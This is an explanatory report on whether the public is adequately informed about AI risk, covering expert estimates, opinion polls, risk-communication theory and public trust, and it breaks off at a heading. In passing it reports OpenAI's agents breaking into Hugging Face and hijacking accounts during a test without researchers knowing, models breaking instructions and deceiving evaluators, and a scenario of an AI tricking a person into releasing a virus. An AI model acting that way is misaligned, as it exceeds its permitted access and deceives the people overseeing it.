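# Is the public adequately informed about AI risk? Company messages, activist campaigns and public understanding

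## What would it mean to inform the public adequately about AI risk?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does tasks that used to require human thought, such as writing, programming and planning. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build the most capable systems and sell them to the public as chatbots and to businesses as tools. "AI risk" is a loose name for everything that could go wrong with AI, from a wrong answer about a medicine to human extinction. People hear conflicting accounts of these dangers from the companies, politicians, the press and groups that campaign to change public opinion or policy on AI risk. Judging whether people know enough requires a standard that fits the decision they face, because someone choosing a chatbot needs different facts from someone voting on an AI law.

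### The dangers at issue

The most familiar dangers are everyday harms, such as bad advice from a chatbot or a lost job. In the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, pictures self-driving trucks running on the interstate around the clock and fears for his job.

Misuse means using AI to harm others. Steph Guerra, a biologist at the research institute RAND, worries about tools that help scientists plan experiments. According to Mediafax's *De la accidente nucleare la pierderea locurilor de muncă*, which summarizes a WIRED feature, such tools could let malicious users develop a dangerous pathogen with less time and expertise.

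Loss of control means that AI systems act against their operators' wishes in ways people cannot stop. A small foretaste came in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into another AI company, Hugging Face, during a test. The OpenAI researchers who ran the test did not know it was happening, according to Insider.gr's report on a *Bloomberg* article. The Los Angeles Times, in *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), put the number of AI agents involved at 700. (An agent is an AI program that carries out tasks on its own and does more than answer questions.)

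Extinction risk is the chance that AI causes the death of all humans. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns to stop the race to build such systems, means literally every person, and he thinks this is the most likely outcome. In one scenario, described by Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project in Vesti.bg's *Наистина ли изкуственият интелект ще убие всички ни?*, an AI much cleverer than today's tricks a person into making and releasing a lethal virus. Most such scenarios involve superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. "Existential risk" is a wider term that also covers a future in which people survive but have permanently lost control over what happens.

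The categories overlap. A terrorist who designs a virus with a chatbot's help is a case of misuse, Larsen's deceived lab worker is one of lost control, and either could in principle end in extinction. But the remedies are quite different, and a person who has heard only that "AI is dangerous" cannot tell which remedy a politician is offering.

### How the warnings went public

Researchers had argued about these dangers for decades before two short texts brought them to a general audience. In March 2023, a week after OpenAI released its GPT-4 model, the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training anything more powerful for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed, but the laboratories did not pause. The signatories included Yoshua Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour; the computer scientist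 Stuart Russell; Elon Musk; Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak; and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. They worried about propaganda and the automation of jobs as well as losing control of AI.

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy non-profit, published the second text, a single sentence stating that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. This time the heads of the leading companies signed: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. So did Bengio, his fellow Turing laureate Geoffrey Hinton and more than 100 professors of AI. According to the Center's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, the organisers wanted to make it easier to speak up about the gravest risks. Critics replied that scientists should attend to harms already happening, and some suspected the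 statement was a public relations exercise.

The statement succeeded in showing outsiders that serious people took the danger seriously, but it contained little information. It gave no probability of extinction, no account of how extinction might happen and no policy. Later warnings filled some of these gaps. In *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), 1,171 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to back an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI development. Two months later, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning, and his colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade above 10%. People following the news now had an estimate, but little help interpreting it.

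### Three tests of an adequate message

Baruch Fischhoff, a decision scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, defines adequate communication in "Duty to Inform", a chapter in a guide to risk communication from the FDA, the US regulator of food and medicines. He considers a communication adequate if it contains the information people need to make effective decisions, and if they can access and understand that information. He had patients, parents and users of household chemicals in mind, but his reasoning applies to any product.

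The test of content turns on what Fischhoff calls materiality: a message should contain any information that might affect a significant fraction of people's choices. His favourite illustration is an operation in which surgeons scrape out the artery leading to the brain. It lowers the risk of a stroke, and many things can go wrong. Fischhoff (2000), in *Need to Know*, explains how to find out which of them patients must hear about. The analyst simulates a population of patients who differ in health and in values, and for all of whom the surgery would be worthwhile if it carried no risk. For each patient the analyst works out the operation's expected utility:

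expected utility = p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + … + pₙuₙ

where each p is the probability of a consequence and each u is how good or bad that consequence would be for this patient. Then the analyst adds one risk and counts the patients for whom the total drops from positive to negative. They are the people who should refuse the operation once they know. The risk of death changes the decision for 15% of patients, stroke for 5% and facial paralysis for 3%. Broken teeth change it for 0.01%. Ten risks are on the list, and three of them do nearly all the work, which is why Fischhoff thinks that saying everything may be worth little more than saying nothing.

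Publishing information does not ensure that people can find it, so access is a separate requirement. Fischhoff's test is whether most people can reach the information in a few steps, using their normal ways of searching. Most American consumers receive an information sheet with their prescription, yet few can find what they need in it, or even try. When first-time mothers searched the web about vaccination, their search terms were more likely to lead them to sites run by vaccine sceptics than to sites run by proponents.

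A message passes the test of understanding only if most people can learn enough from it to make sound choices. A US court once required a notice on dietary supplements stating that the FDA had not approved them. Some readers thought the notice showed hostility to alternative medicine. Others concluded that the product must be so effective that the FDA was overlooking its side effects. The confusion did no harm in the one decision that researchers examined, about a herb for prostate trouble, because none of the men trusted the herb enough to rely on it for long. A message should therefore be judged by the quality of the decisions people make after reading it, which a quiz on its wording would not measure.

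Research can measure how many people a message reached, but deciding how many is enough, or what counts as "most" people or a "significant fraction", is a value judgement. The FDA chapter leaves that judgement to policy makers. Any verdict on whether the public is adequately informed about AI risk will involve the same sort of judgement.

### The consumer and the citizen

What people need to know depends on what they are deciding. In *Communicating scientific uncertainty*, Fischhoff and Davis (2014) distinguish three kinds of decision. Some people are waiting for a signal to act, such as when to evacuate before a hurricane. Others are choosing among fixed options, such as medical treatments. Others are still working out what the options could be, such as ways to regulate nanotechnology.

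Someone choosing a chatbot has a fixed set of options. The facts that matter to her choice include how often each product gets health questions wrong, what the company does with her conversations and whether the product is suitable for her child. She needs them when she signs up, in a form that helps her judge when to double-check an answer. Extinction risk hardly matters to this choice, because it is about the same whichever product she picks. Fischhoff's chapter has a close parallel in *Cryptosporidium*, a parasite that sometimes gets into drinking water. Laboratories detect it so slowly that a notice to boil water comes too late for people with weak immune systems, however it is worded. He suggests that the money might do more good if the authorities spent it on bottled water.

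A citizen is in the other position. She can support compulsory safety tests, legal liability for companies, a pause (a halt to the development of more powerful systems, for a set time or until conditions are met) or no new rules at all, and someone may yet propose a new option. Material facts for her include how a catastrophe would happen, how likely informed people think it is, why they differ, and the benefits and drawbacks of each policy. She will probably get these facts second-hand, from journalists, politicians or a friend who follows the subject. This is not necessarily a failure, since Fischhoff allows that trusted go-betweens sometimes serve people better than direct messages do.

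A voter's task is also harder than a consumer's, and better wording will not fix that. A consumer may discover next week that the chatbot was wrong about the train times, but a voter who backs the wrong AI policy may never find out, or may find out too late to vote again. A company could therefore inform its customers quite well about its product and still give them almost no information for judging AI policy as voters.

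### Awareness, concern, knowledge and salience

Opinion polls seldom measure how informed people are in this sense, though readers can easily mistake the results for such a measure. Awareness means having heard of a risk, and concern means worrying about it. Knowledge means being able to say roughly how the harm would happen and what might prevent it. Salience is how high the issue ranks among the things a person votes or acts on.

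Theusch, the truck driver, shows that awareness, knowledge and worry do not always go together. He brought up the film *Terminator*, so he is aware of the idea that machines might kill everyone. But he worries mainly about his job, and he told the reporter that he has no means of controlling where AI goes. If he told a pollster that AI is developing too fast, as 64% of Americans in the same article did, the pollster would learn little about what he knows. Many AI researchers, by contrast, know the arguments for extinction risk thoroughly and do not worry about it.

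Question wording affects what a survey can show about public understanding. In July 2023, 70% of 1,001 US voters agreed with the Center for AI Safety's sentence on AI risk when pollsters asked about it (Kestin and Soares, 2026, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*). This was a prompted question, meaning that it named the risk, so it shows how people react to the sentence but not whether they had already heard of the danger. An unprompted question, which leaves people to name the risk themselves, is better for measuring that. Kestin and Soares also surveyed the audience at a Harvard book talk by Soares and found that confidence rose most among those who had known little beforehand. They asked how likely a catastrophe was and how sure people were, but not about the arguments, so their results don't show whether these people understood the issue better after the talk.

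### When the experts disagree

Surgeons can state the risk of death in an operation because hospitals have recorded past deaths. No such record exists for human extinction, so people who want a figure usually ask experts for estimates instead.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 survey by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. Asked how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity, 1,321 of them gave a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The median is the middle answer, while a minority of very high answers raises the mean. A campaigner and a sceptic can therefore each quote the survey honestly and leave quite different impressions.

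Aaron Scher of MIRI drifted further from the data in TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), a report from Washington state's public affairs broadcaster. He gave the surveyed researchers' median as roughly a 10% chance that the technology "kills us all". AI Impacts worded the question in several ways, which may explain why his figure is twice as high. But the wording above also covered disempowerment, which "kills us all" omits.

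Some researchers reject the survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, declined AI Impacts' invitation after reading the questions because he thought many of them presupposed an existential threat, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. About one in seven of the roughly 20,000 people invited took part. If worried researchers were more or less likely to answer than unworried ones, the figures are off by an unknown amount. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, from October 2025, the survey's leader defended its methods as more robust than critics think and promised results from a 2024 round.

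The 2023 answers are out of date because the technology has changed so much since then. The news site Cybernews questioned 103 AI researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026, and Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports the results. Asked for the biggest risk of the next ten years, 37.9% chose misuse by people, 28.2% chose effects on the structure of society, such as power concentrated in a few companies, and 20.4% chose AI systems that pursue goals their designers did not intend. More than four in ten gave at least a 10% chance of a catastrophe caused by AI this century, according to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*, yet nearly half expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run. These views are compatible, since a person can expect a good outcome and still think a one in ten chance of disaster is far too high. That may be why 39.2% wanted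 to slow the most advanced development and a further 15.7% wanted to suspend it for a time. The exact percentages deserve little weight, because the sample was small and the respondents came from very different specialities.

Policy experts have other worries. In a 2026 Council on Foreign Relations survey of 350 experts, the top concerns included labour market disruption, democratic backsliding and AI companies gaining power over the governments meant to oversee them.

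Individual estimates vary even more. *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) collects several from people in the industry. The newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk, and Omni reports the results in *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*. The figures are answers to different questions.

| Who | Event | Time limit | Condition | Estimate | Source |
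|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | None | None | Median 5%, mean 16.2% | Kestin and Soares |
| 103 AI researchers, October 2026 | Catastrophe caused by AI | This century | None | At least 10%, from over four in ten | Alliancy |
| Three mathematics professors at Chalmers, Gothenburg | Extinction or comparable permanent loss of human control | 2050 | None | 60–80% | Omni |
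| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Extinction | Ten years | None | Above 10% | Los Angeles Times |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI | Extinction | None | None | About 50% | Klainerman |
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | Extinction | Three years | No regulation or coordinated slowdown | 70% | Klainerman |

Williams's 70%, for instance, is a forecast for a world in which governments and companies do nothing. Someone who expects them to act could accept it and still give a much lower overall figure. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), an overview of the field, likewise attributes much of the variation in estimates to what people mean by "doom" and to their assumptions about how AI will develop, how hard it is to control and how institutions will respond.

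The remaining disagreement is real, and some of it is about whether a figure for the risk means anything. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, argues in Vesti.bg that a scientific claim has to be open to refutation. For comparison, the article cites Elon Musk's promises to send people to Mars, which can be checked against whether his company has a working ship or a lander. It has neither. Forecasts of extinction seldom include anything similar to check. Khlaaf also warns of catastrophic failures if anyone lets AI operate nuclear systems, a danger that engineers can evaluate.

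Other sceptics doubt particular steps in the story. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning who also holds a doctorate in microbiology, compares automated virus-making to Lego without the instructions, since tipping out the bricks does not build the model. Larsen replies that scientists already talk through their laboratory experiments with AI assistants. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue more broadly in their essay "AI as Normal Technology" that powerful inventions take decades to spread through an economy, which leaves people time to adapt and keep control. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks the bigger danger is that a few owners of AI will come to filter everything people read and hear.

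Khlaaf's objection is the strongest of these, and it seriously weakens a bare percentage given without an account of how the catastrophe would happen. It is less effective against the worry behind the percentage, because parts of that account can be tested. Researchers can check whether models break their instructions or deceive the people evaluating them, and TVW mentions reports of both. Such results fall far short of showing that an AI could kill everyone, but they are the kind of evidence Khlaaf asks for. Her objection also applies to a confident "practically zero", which has no track record either. According to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, Hinton called a 10% chance within a decade not unreasonable and conceded in the same interview that "nobody knows how to estimate it". Many of his colleagues may be equally unsure.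 A 2025 survey that Tech Brew (2025) covered found more uncertainty among the researchers closest to the technology, whose range of views a few loud voices had drowned out.

### What an accurate message could say

A message about extinction risk can be calibrated even though it cannot give the right number. A calibrated message states the risk with the confidence the evidence supports, which in practice means giving the range of expert views and explaining why they differ.

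Informing the public adequately would mean telling people that AI already does everyday harm, that people can misuse it, and that models have done things in tests that their operators did not want. It would also mean telling them that experts disagree about whether far more powerful systems could kill everyone. All of this would fit on a page. In 2023, AI researchers' median estimate of the chance of either human extinction or permanent disempowerment was 5%. Some experts think the danger is negligible, some put it above 50%, and others refuse to give a figure because they think too little is known. They disagree about whether current methods lead to superintelligence, whether anyone could control it, whether software could carry out the physical steps of a catastrophe, and whether governments would intervene. Telling the public as settled fact that AI will kill everyone would not meet this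 standard, and neither would saying that experts dismiss the risk as science fiction.

Fischhoff (2013), in *The sciences of science communication*, separates what an audience needs to know from what it would be nice to know. For some policies, experts' disagreement over the size of the risk is only nice to know. Someone who would support compulsory safety tests whether the risk was 1% or 50% doesn't need to hear about that disagreement to decide how to vote. A pause would have far greater downsides, including delayed medicines and lost income, so the same person might support one at 50% and oppose it at 1%. The more drastic the policy, the more voters need to know how far apart the experts are and why.

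## What do ordinary people believe about the dangers of AI?

More than half of Americans expect AI to do them more harm than good in daily life, and in the autumn of 2026 nearly three-quarters told pollsters they were concerned that it could threaten human survival. Far fewer mention that threat in answer to open-ended questions. Pollsters seldom ask how much people know about the threat, so that is harder to find out.

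### Jobs, privacy and other everyday harms

Pew Research Center, a polling organisation in Washington, has asked Americans since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned or more excited. Its report *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) found that 52% of the 3,488 adults surveyed in June 2026 were more concerned than excited, up from 37% in 2021. Only 9% were more excited. Among people over 30, most of the increase came in the first two years, but adults under 30 kept growing more concerned, and 55% of them are now more concerned than excited.

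Other pollsters found a similar trend with different questions. In December 2025, 63% of 1,001 registered voters were extremely or very worried about AI, up 7 points from two years earlier, according to Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*. In March 2026, Quinnipiac University found that 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, up 11 points from April 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026).

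However, the Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans want to feel in control of AI* reports that AI makes around four in ten voters "worried", a smaller share than three years before. Slightly more of these voters expected AI to be helpful (42%) than harmful (39%). Feeling worried is not the same as being more concerned than excited, so this decline and the growing unease in other polls could both be real. But three pollsters with separate samples found unease growing, and their agreement is stronger evidence than a single contrary result.

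Much of the worry is about work. In Pew's June survey, 71% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in the United States over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024, and 5% expected it to increase the number. A year earlier, Reuters and the polling firm Ipsos surveyed 4,446 adults. According to Newsmax's *Reuters/Ipsos Poll* (2025), 71% were concerned that AI would put too many people out of work permanently, and 77% worried that people would use it to stir up political chaos. Two-thirds feared that people would give up human relationships for AI companions, and 61% were concerned about the electricity AI uses.

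People tend to be hopeful about AI in medical research but pessimistic about its effect on many other areas of life. The most detailed evidence comes from *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center. It covers two surveys of about 1,300 adults each, in the spring and summer of 2026, and asked what effect AI would have over ten years on 13 areas of life. In medical research, 57% expected a good effect and 16% a bad one. In the other 12 areas, more people expected a bad effect than a good one, by the widest margins on privacy (69% to 6%), children's safety online (61% to 11%) and jobs (58% to 12%).

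Many people expect both benefits and harms from the same use of AI. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), 69.5% of Americans agreed that using AI in science and technology would have harmful unintended outcomes, and 51.7% agreed that it would have valuable ones. Because these shares add up to 121.2%, at least 21.2% must have agreed with both statements. A poll that made people choose between "good" and "bad" would not identify this group.

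People also expect AI to be worse for society than for themselves. In Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), a February 2026 survey of 5,119 adults, 40% expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years and 31% expected a negative effect on themselves. This difference may help explain why people who call AI dangerous still use it. About half of the respondents used chatbots, and a fifth of all respondents had used one for medical advice.

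### Could AI destroy humanity?

Several pollsters asked Americans about the gravest danger from AI within about three weeks in September 2026, when warnings from current and former Anthropic employees were in the headlines. Public First, a London research firm, surveyed 2,064 adults online for Politico from 13 to 15 September. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% said it was "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. In total, 63% saw at least a moderate risk, with a margin of error of plus or minus 2.2 points.

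The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) found that 17% of both Donald Trump's and Kamala Harris's 2024 voters chose "almost certain". Most of the difference between the two groups was in the next answer down, with 26% of Harris voters and 17% of Trump voters seeing a significant risk. The parties were much further apart on how serious AI's risks are. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called them very serious in a poll that the firm conducted with The Economist from 18 to 21 September. "AI risks" includes jobs, privacy and much else besides extinction, and the parties may disagree more about those.

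The highest figure came from the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, in which 73% of adults were very concerned (38%) or somewhat concerned (35%) that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Another 25% were not so concerned or not concerned at all.

In two polls, people were more worried about humans using AI to do harm than about AI doing harm on its own. When Quinnipiac asked people to choose, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing so. CBS News and YouGov surveyed 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September. Most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and a larger majority worried that people would use the models to do harm, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026). When the Foundation for American Innovation asked voters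 to choose between economic disruption and AI escaping human control, they leaned towards economic disruption as the greater fear.

The AI researchers in the Cybernews survey also worried more about people misusing AI than about AI causing harm on its own, so the public's greater concern about misuse is not a sign of ignorance.

Another often quoted figure comes from the survey by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, which the Los Angeles Times published on 8 October. About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many wanted the government to protect workers. People can want AI kept under control without expecting it to escape, so the figure doesn't show how many expect that to happen.

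### Why 27% and 73% can both be true

A few months before the September polls, the American magazine The Argument reported a much lower figure. In its survey of 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026, 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). Fear appears to have nearly tripled over the summer, but the pollsters asked different questions. Some of the increase may still be real, since the summer brought news of AI agents breaking into computer systems.

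A woman who thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will end humanity could give different answers to three polls without changing her mind. She would tell The Argument's pollsters that extinction is not likely, may well tell Public First that the risk is "moderate", and would tell Quinnipiac that she is concerned, because a 10% chance of everyone dying is plainly concerning. She would count towards the 63% and the 73% but not the 27%.

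Each wording implies a threshold. "Likely" usually means more than 50%, while "moderate risk" could mean anything from a few per cent upwards. Concern also depends on how bad the outcome would be, so someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% can reasonably be very concerned. YouGov's daily question in Britain for 10 September 2026 used another threshold, asking whether AI ending all human life was a "realistic or unrealistic prospect". The woman whose estimate was one in ten could honestly give either answer. Most people probably have no number in mind and may rely even more on the wording, because the answer options give them a scale they lacked.

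| Pollster and date | Sample | What people were asked about | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov for the AI Policy Institute, 18–21 July 2023 | 1,001 voters | Whether AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race | About 75% said it could | Axios |
| The Argument, 29 May–3 June 2026 | 3,008 registered voters | Whether extinction because of AI is likely | 27% said it is | Jain |
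| Public First for Politico, 13–15 September 2026 | 2,064 adults | The level of risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 63% at least moderate, 37% at least significant | The Express Tribune |
| Quinnipiac, released 30 September 2026 | US adults | Concern that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% at least somewhat concerned, 38% very concerned | Quinnipiac University Poll |

The September polls look much more alike without their mildest worried answers. Leaving out "moderate" lowers Politico's figure from 63% to 37%, and leaving out "somewhat concerned" lowers Quinnipiac's from 73% to 38%. So between a quarter and two-fifths of Americans appear to believe strongly that AI endangers humanity. Another quarter to a third will agree if they can choose a mild answer.

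Headlines tend to lose this distinction. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) presents a judgement about the size of a risk as fear, although some of the 26% who chose "moderate" may not be afraid. Bloomberg Government's headline, in which AI is "likely to harm" more than half the country, omits that the question asked people to weigh harm against good. The majority it describes could include people who expect large benefits and slightly larger harms.

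The July 2023 result in the table suggests another reason for caution. Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023), commissioned by a think tank that favours a cautious approach to AI, found that about three in four Democrats and Republicans alike already believed AI could eventually threaten the human race. After three more years of warnings and incidents, Quinnipiac found 73% concerned about much the same thing. The wordings differ too much for a precise comparison, but the two figures don't suggest a rise. "Could eventually" is such a weak claim that most people agreed with it before the subject became prominent, which leaves little room for the question to register a change.

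None of these comparisons can measure the effect of wording exactly, because the dates and samples differ too. Measuring it exactly would require an experiment in which a pollster randomly splits one sample and asks each half a differently worded question.

### What people name without a prompt

In June 2025, Pew Research Center asked 5,023 adults to rate AI's risks and benefits for society, and asked those who gave a high or low rating to explain the main reason in their own words (*How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*, 2025). Pew's *Americans on the risks, benefits of AI* reports that 57% rated the risks as high or very high. Of these people, 27% said their main reason was that AI erodes human abilities and connections, for example by making people lazy. Another 18% mentioned misinformation, 17% doubted that people could control AI, and 11% mentioned crime and other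 malicious uses.

About one American in ten (17% of 57%) gave a worry about control as the main reason for a high rating. Not all of them had runaway machines in mind. One man in the category wrote that society would be too slow to regulate AI, which is a complaint about governments. But each person gave only a main reason, so some who wrote about laziness or fake videos may also have feared extinction. Many people evidently know the idea of dangerous machines from films. Eileen Yam of Pew told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast, that a notable share of the written answers mentioned *Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

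The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit concerned with public awareness of such dangers, asks about extinction directly but does not mention AI. Respondents list three events, from most to least probable, that they believe could cause human extinction within the next 100 years. The Observatory counts them as aware of the risk if AI is on the list. "Robots" and "computers" also count, but "technology" doesn't. According to the Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*, the share rose from 7% in December 2022 to 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024, 24% in December 2025 and 34% in August 2026. ("Xrisk" is short for existential risk.)

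Each wave had about 300 respondents, so some of the movement is bound to be chance. The standard error of a difference between two waves is the typical size of the change that chance alone would produce. For the last two waves it is

√(0.24 × 0.76 / 300 + 0.34 × 0.66 / 300) ≈ 0.037

or 3.7 percentage points. The usual 95% margin is 1.96 times as large, a little over 7 points. The best estimate of the rise is therefore 10 points, and anything from about 3 to 17 is compatible with the answers. Over the whole period the rise is 27 points with a margin of about 6, which is far too large to put down to chance.

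The Observatory also thinks awareness is growing faster than before, though it calls this somewhat speculative. The share grew by 0.45 points a month between April 2024 and December 2025, and by 1.25 points a month after that. But with only 300 people per wave, the difference of 0.8 points has a 95% margin of error of about 1.1, so it could easily be zero.

These calculations also wrongly assume that the respondents are a random sample of Americans. The Observatory recruits them through Prolific, a website where people sign up for paid studies. They spend time online and have probably seen more about AI than the average American. If they differ from other Americans by the same amount in every wave, the 34% is too high but the trend is still accurate. Part of the trend could, however, come from changes in Prolific's membership since 2022, if there were any. Pollsters usually try to correct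 an unbalanced sample by giving some answers more weight, which makes the result less precise. The Annenberg centre's weighting widened its margin of error by about 29%, even though it started from a random sample. Similar weighting would widen the Observatory's margin to about 9 points, and the latest rise would then be only just distinguishable from zero.

Readers of the December 2025 results raised two other objections. The Observatory would count someone who knows all about AI risk as unaware if she thought nuclear war, a pandemic and an asteroid were more likely. Also, knowing that a person puts AI in the top three doesn't tell us how likely that person thinks extinction is. The author at the Existential Risk Observatory accepted both points but doubted that they mattered much. He said that asking for probabilities had worked worse, because many people gave a number, sometimes a high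 one, without seeing any danger from AI. He also called the method rough and thought that neither the 24% nor the 34% meant much by itself.

He is right to rely on the trend more than the level. When asked directly, about three-quarters of Americans agreed that AI might threaten humanity, both in 2023 and in 2026. Over roughly the same period, the share who named AI without prompting nearly tripled, from 12% to 34%. Most people had been willing to accept the idea for years, and it now comes to mind far more readily. But a respondent who writes "robots" after watching *Terminator* counts the same as one who has read about AI agents breaking into a company's servers.

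### Whom people trust

Most people have to learn about AI second-hand, so it matters whom they trust. Quinnipiac found that 45% of Americans had no trust at all in the leaders of AI companies, 29% did not have much, and only 3% had a lot. In May 2026, CBS News and YouGov asked 2,064 adults why the companies encourage people to use AI. According to CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026), the most common answers were to give themselves more power and to replace human workers. Smaller majorities said the companies wanted to advance science and medicine and to simplify people's tasks.

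The same public is fairly willing to believe these leaders when they warn of catastrophe. In the Politico poll, about half thought that leaders who say AI could kill humanity genuinely believe it, and 26% thought the warnings were marketing. People can, without contradiction, distrust a leader's motives and still believe him when he calls his own product dangerous. If they do reason this way, a company may find it easier to frighten the public than to reassure it.

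Many Americans also doubt that politicians will handle AI well. The AP-NORC survey found that about four in ten trusted neither party on AI, and only about half of each party's supporters thought their party was the better one on the issue. In the CBS poll, two-thirds doubted that government policy would make sure people use AI appropriately.

Confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI varies widely between countries. In a 2023 study by the accounting firm KPMG, reported by Axios, it was 86% in China, 70% in India and 60% in Singapore, but 49% in the United States, 47% in Japan and 45% in Britain. People who trust their regulators may well worry less about the same technology, so American levels of fear are a poor guide to public opinion in Asia, where most people live.

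### What people know

Surveys of AI awareness mostly ask people to rate their own awareness. In the Annenberg centre's summer survey, 76% said they had heard at least a moderate amount about AI, and 5% had heard nothing. The question was about AI in general, so someone who had seen many chatbot advertisements but no warnings about AI's risks could truthfully answer "a great deal".

The question is an unreliable measure even of exposure. The centre had asked 1,240 of the same people about four months earlier, and the correlation between the two sets of answers was 0.56, where 1 would be a perfect match. People cannot have heard less than they had four months before, so many must have forgotten what they had heard or used the scale loosely. In Pew's February survey, 10% of adults were similarly unsure whether they read the AI summaries at the top of search results.

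Annenberg's figures show no consistent link between how much people have heard about AI and how much they worry about it. Adults under 30 had heard more about AI than people over 65, and more of them expected it to be bad for the country (47% against 30%). Frequent users had also heard more than people who never used AI, but far fewer of them were pessimistic (29% against 54%). Using a chatbot every day may teach people something different from reading about it, or optimists may have been quicker to start using AI.

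In Annenberg's surveys, the share of people who answered "not sure" was 7% for AI's effect on jobs and 9% for the accuracy of online news, but 26% for household energy bills and 30% for competition with China. This indirectly suggests that people are more ready to judge what they can picture from their own lives than economics and geopolitics. The 13 areas covered did not include human extinction or loss of control, so the same comparison is not possible for the gravest risks.

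Knowledge of actual events would be much better evidence, and there were many in 2026. OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face on 21 July, but an independent researcher later found signs that the company's agents had already hijacked two accounts there on 13 May and used them to probe the site for weaknesses, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*. OpenAI acknowledged some other incidents only after outsiders had reported them. For part of the year, then, even people who followed the news closely could not have known what had happened.

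It is unclear how many people found out afterwards. Annenberg finished its interviews on 19 July, two days too early to measure this. The Observatory suggests that the summer's incidents, and the heavy coverage of them, raised awareness, but a question about causes of extinction can't show where people got the idea. The share of people who told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in daily life was 55% in March and 53% in September, a difference that could be due to chance. Many people may not have noticed the incidents, or they may have followed them closely and seen no connection with their own lives.

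The headline findings of the autumn polls don't show how many Americans had heard of the break-in at Hugging Face or could describe it, or how many knew that company leaders had warned of human extinction. Politico's question about the leaders' sincerity mentioned the warnings, so people could call the leaders sincere even if they had only just learned of them. There is also no figure for how many people know that developers train their models on huge amounts of data and cannot fully explain why a model behaves as it does. It seems that nobody has measured what the public knows about these three points.

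Measuring what people know about AI risks would not be difficult. A pollster could read out statements, such as "an AI system has broken into another company's computers without its makers knowing at the time", and let people answer true, false or don't know. Including a few invented incidents would show how many people were guessing or were ready to believe anything bad about AI. An open question about how AI could cause a catastrophe would show how many people can describe a way it might happen and how many have only heard that it could.

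## What do the industry's advertisements and paid campaigns tell people?

AI companies' product advertisements show AI helping with work, sport or family life. They hardly mention danger, except as a joke or as a fault in a rival's product. Political groups with money from the industry do warn of danger, but mostly that of falling behind China or driving investment away. Viewers can easily tell who paid for a chatbot advertisement, but they have much more trouble telling who paid for a political message about AI. Some of these messages gave no sign that anyone had paid for them.

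### How much the companies spend

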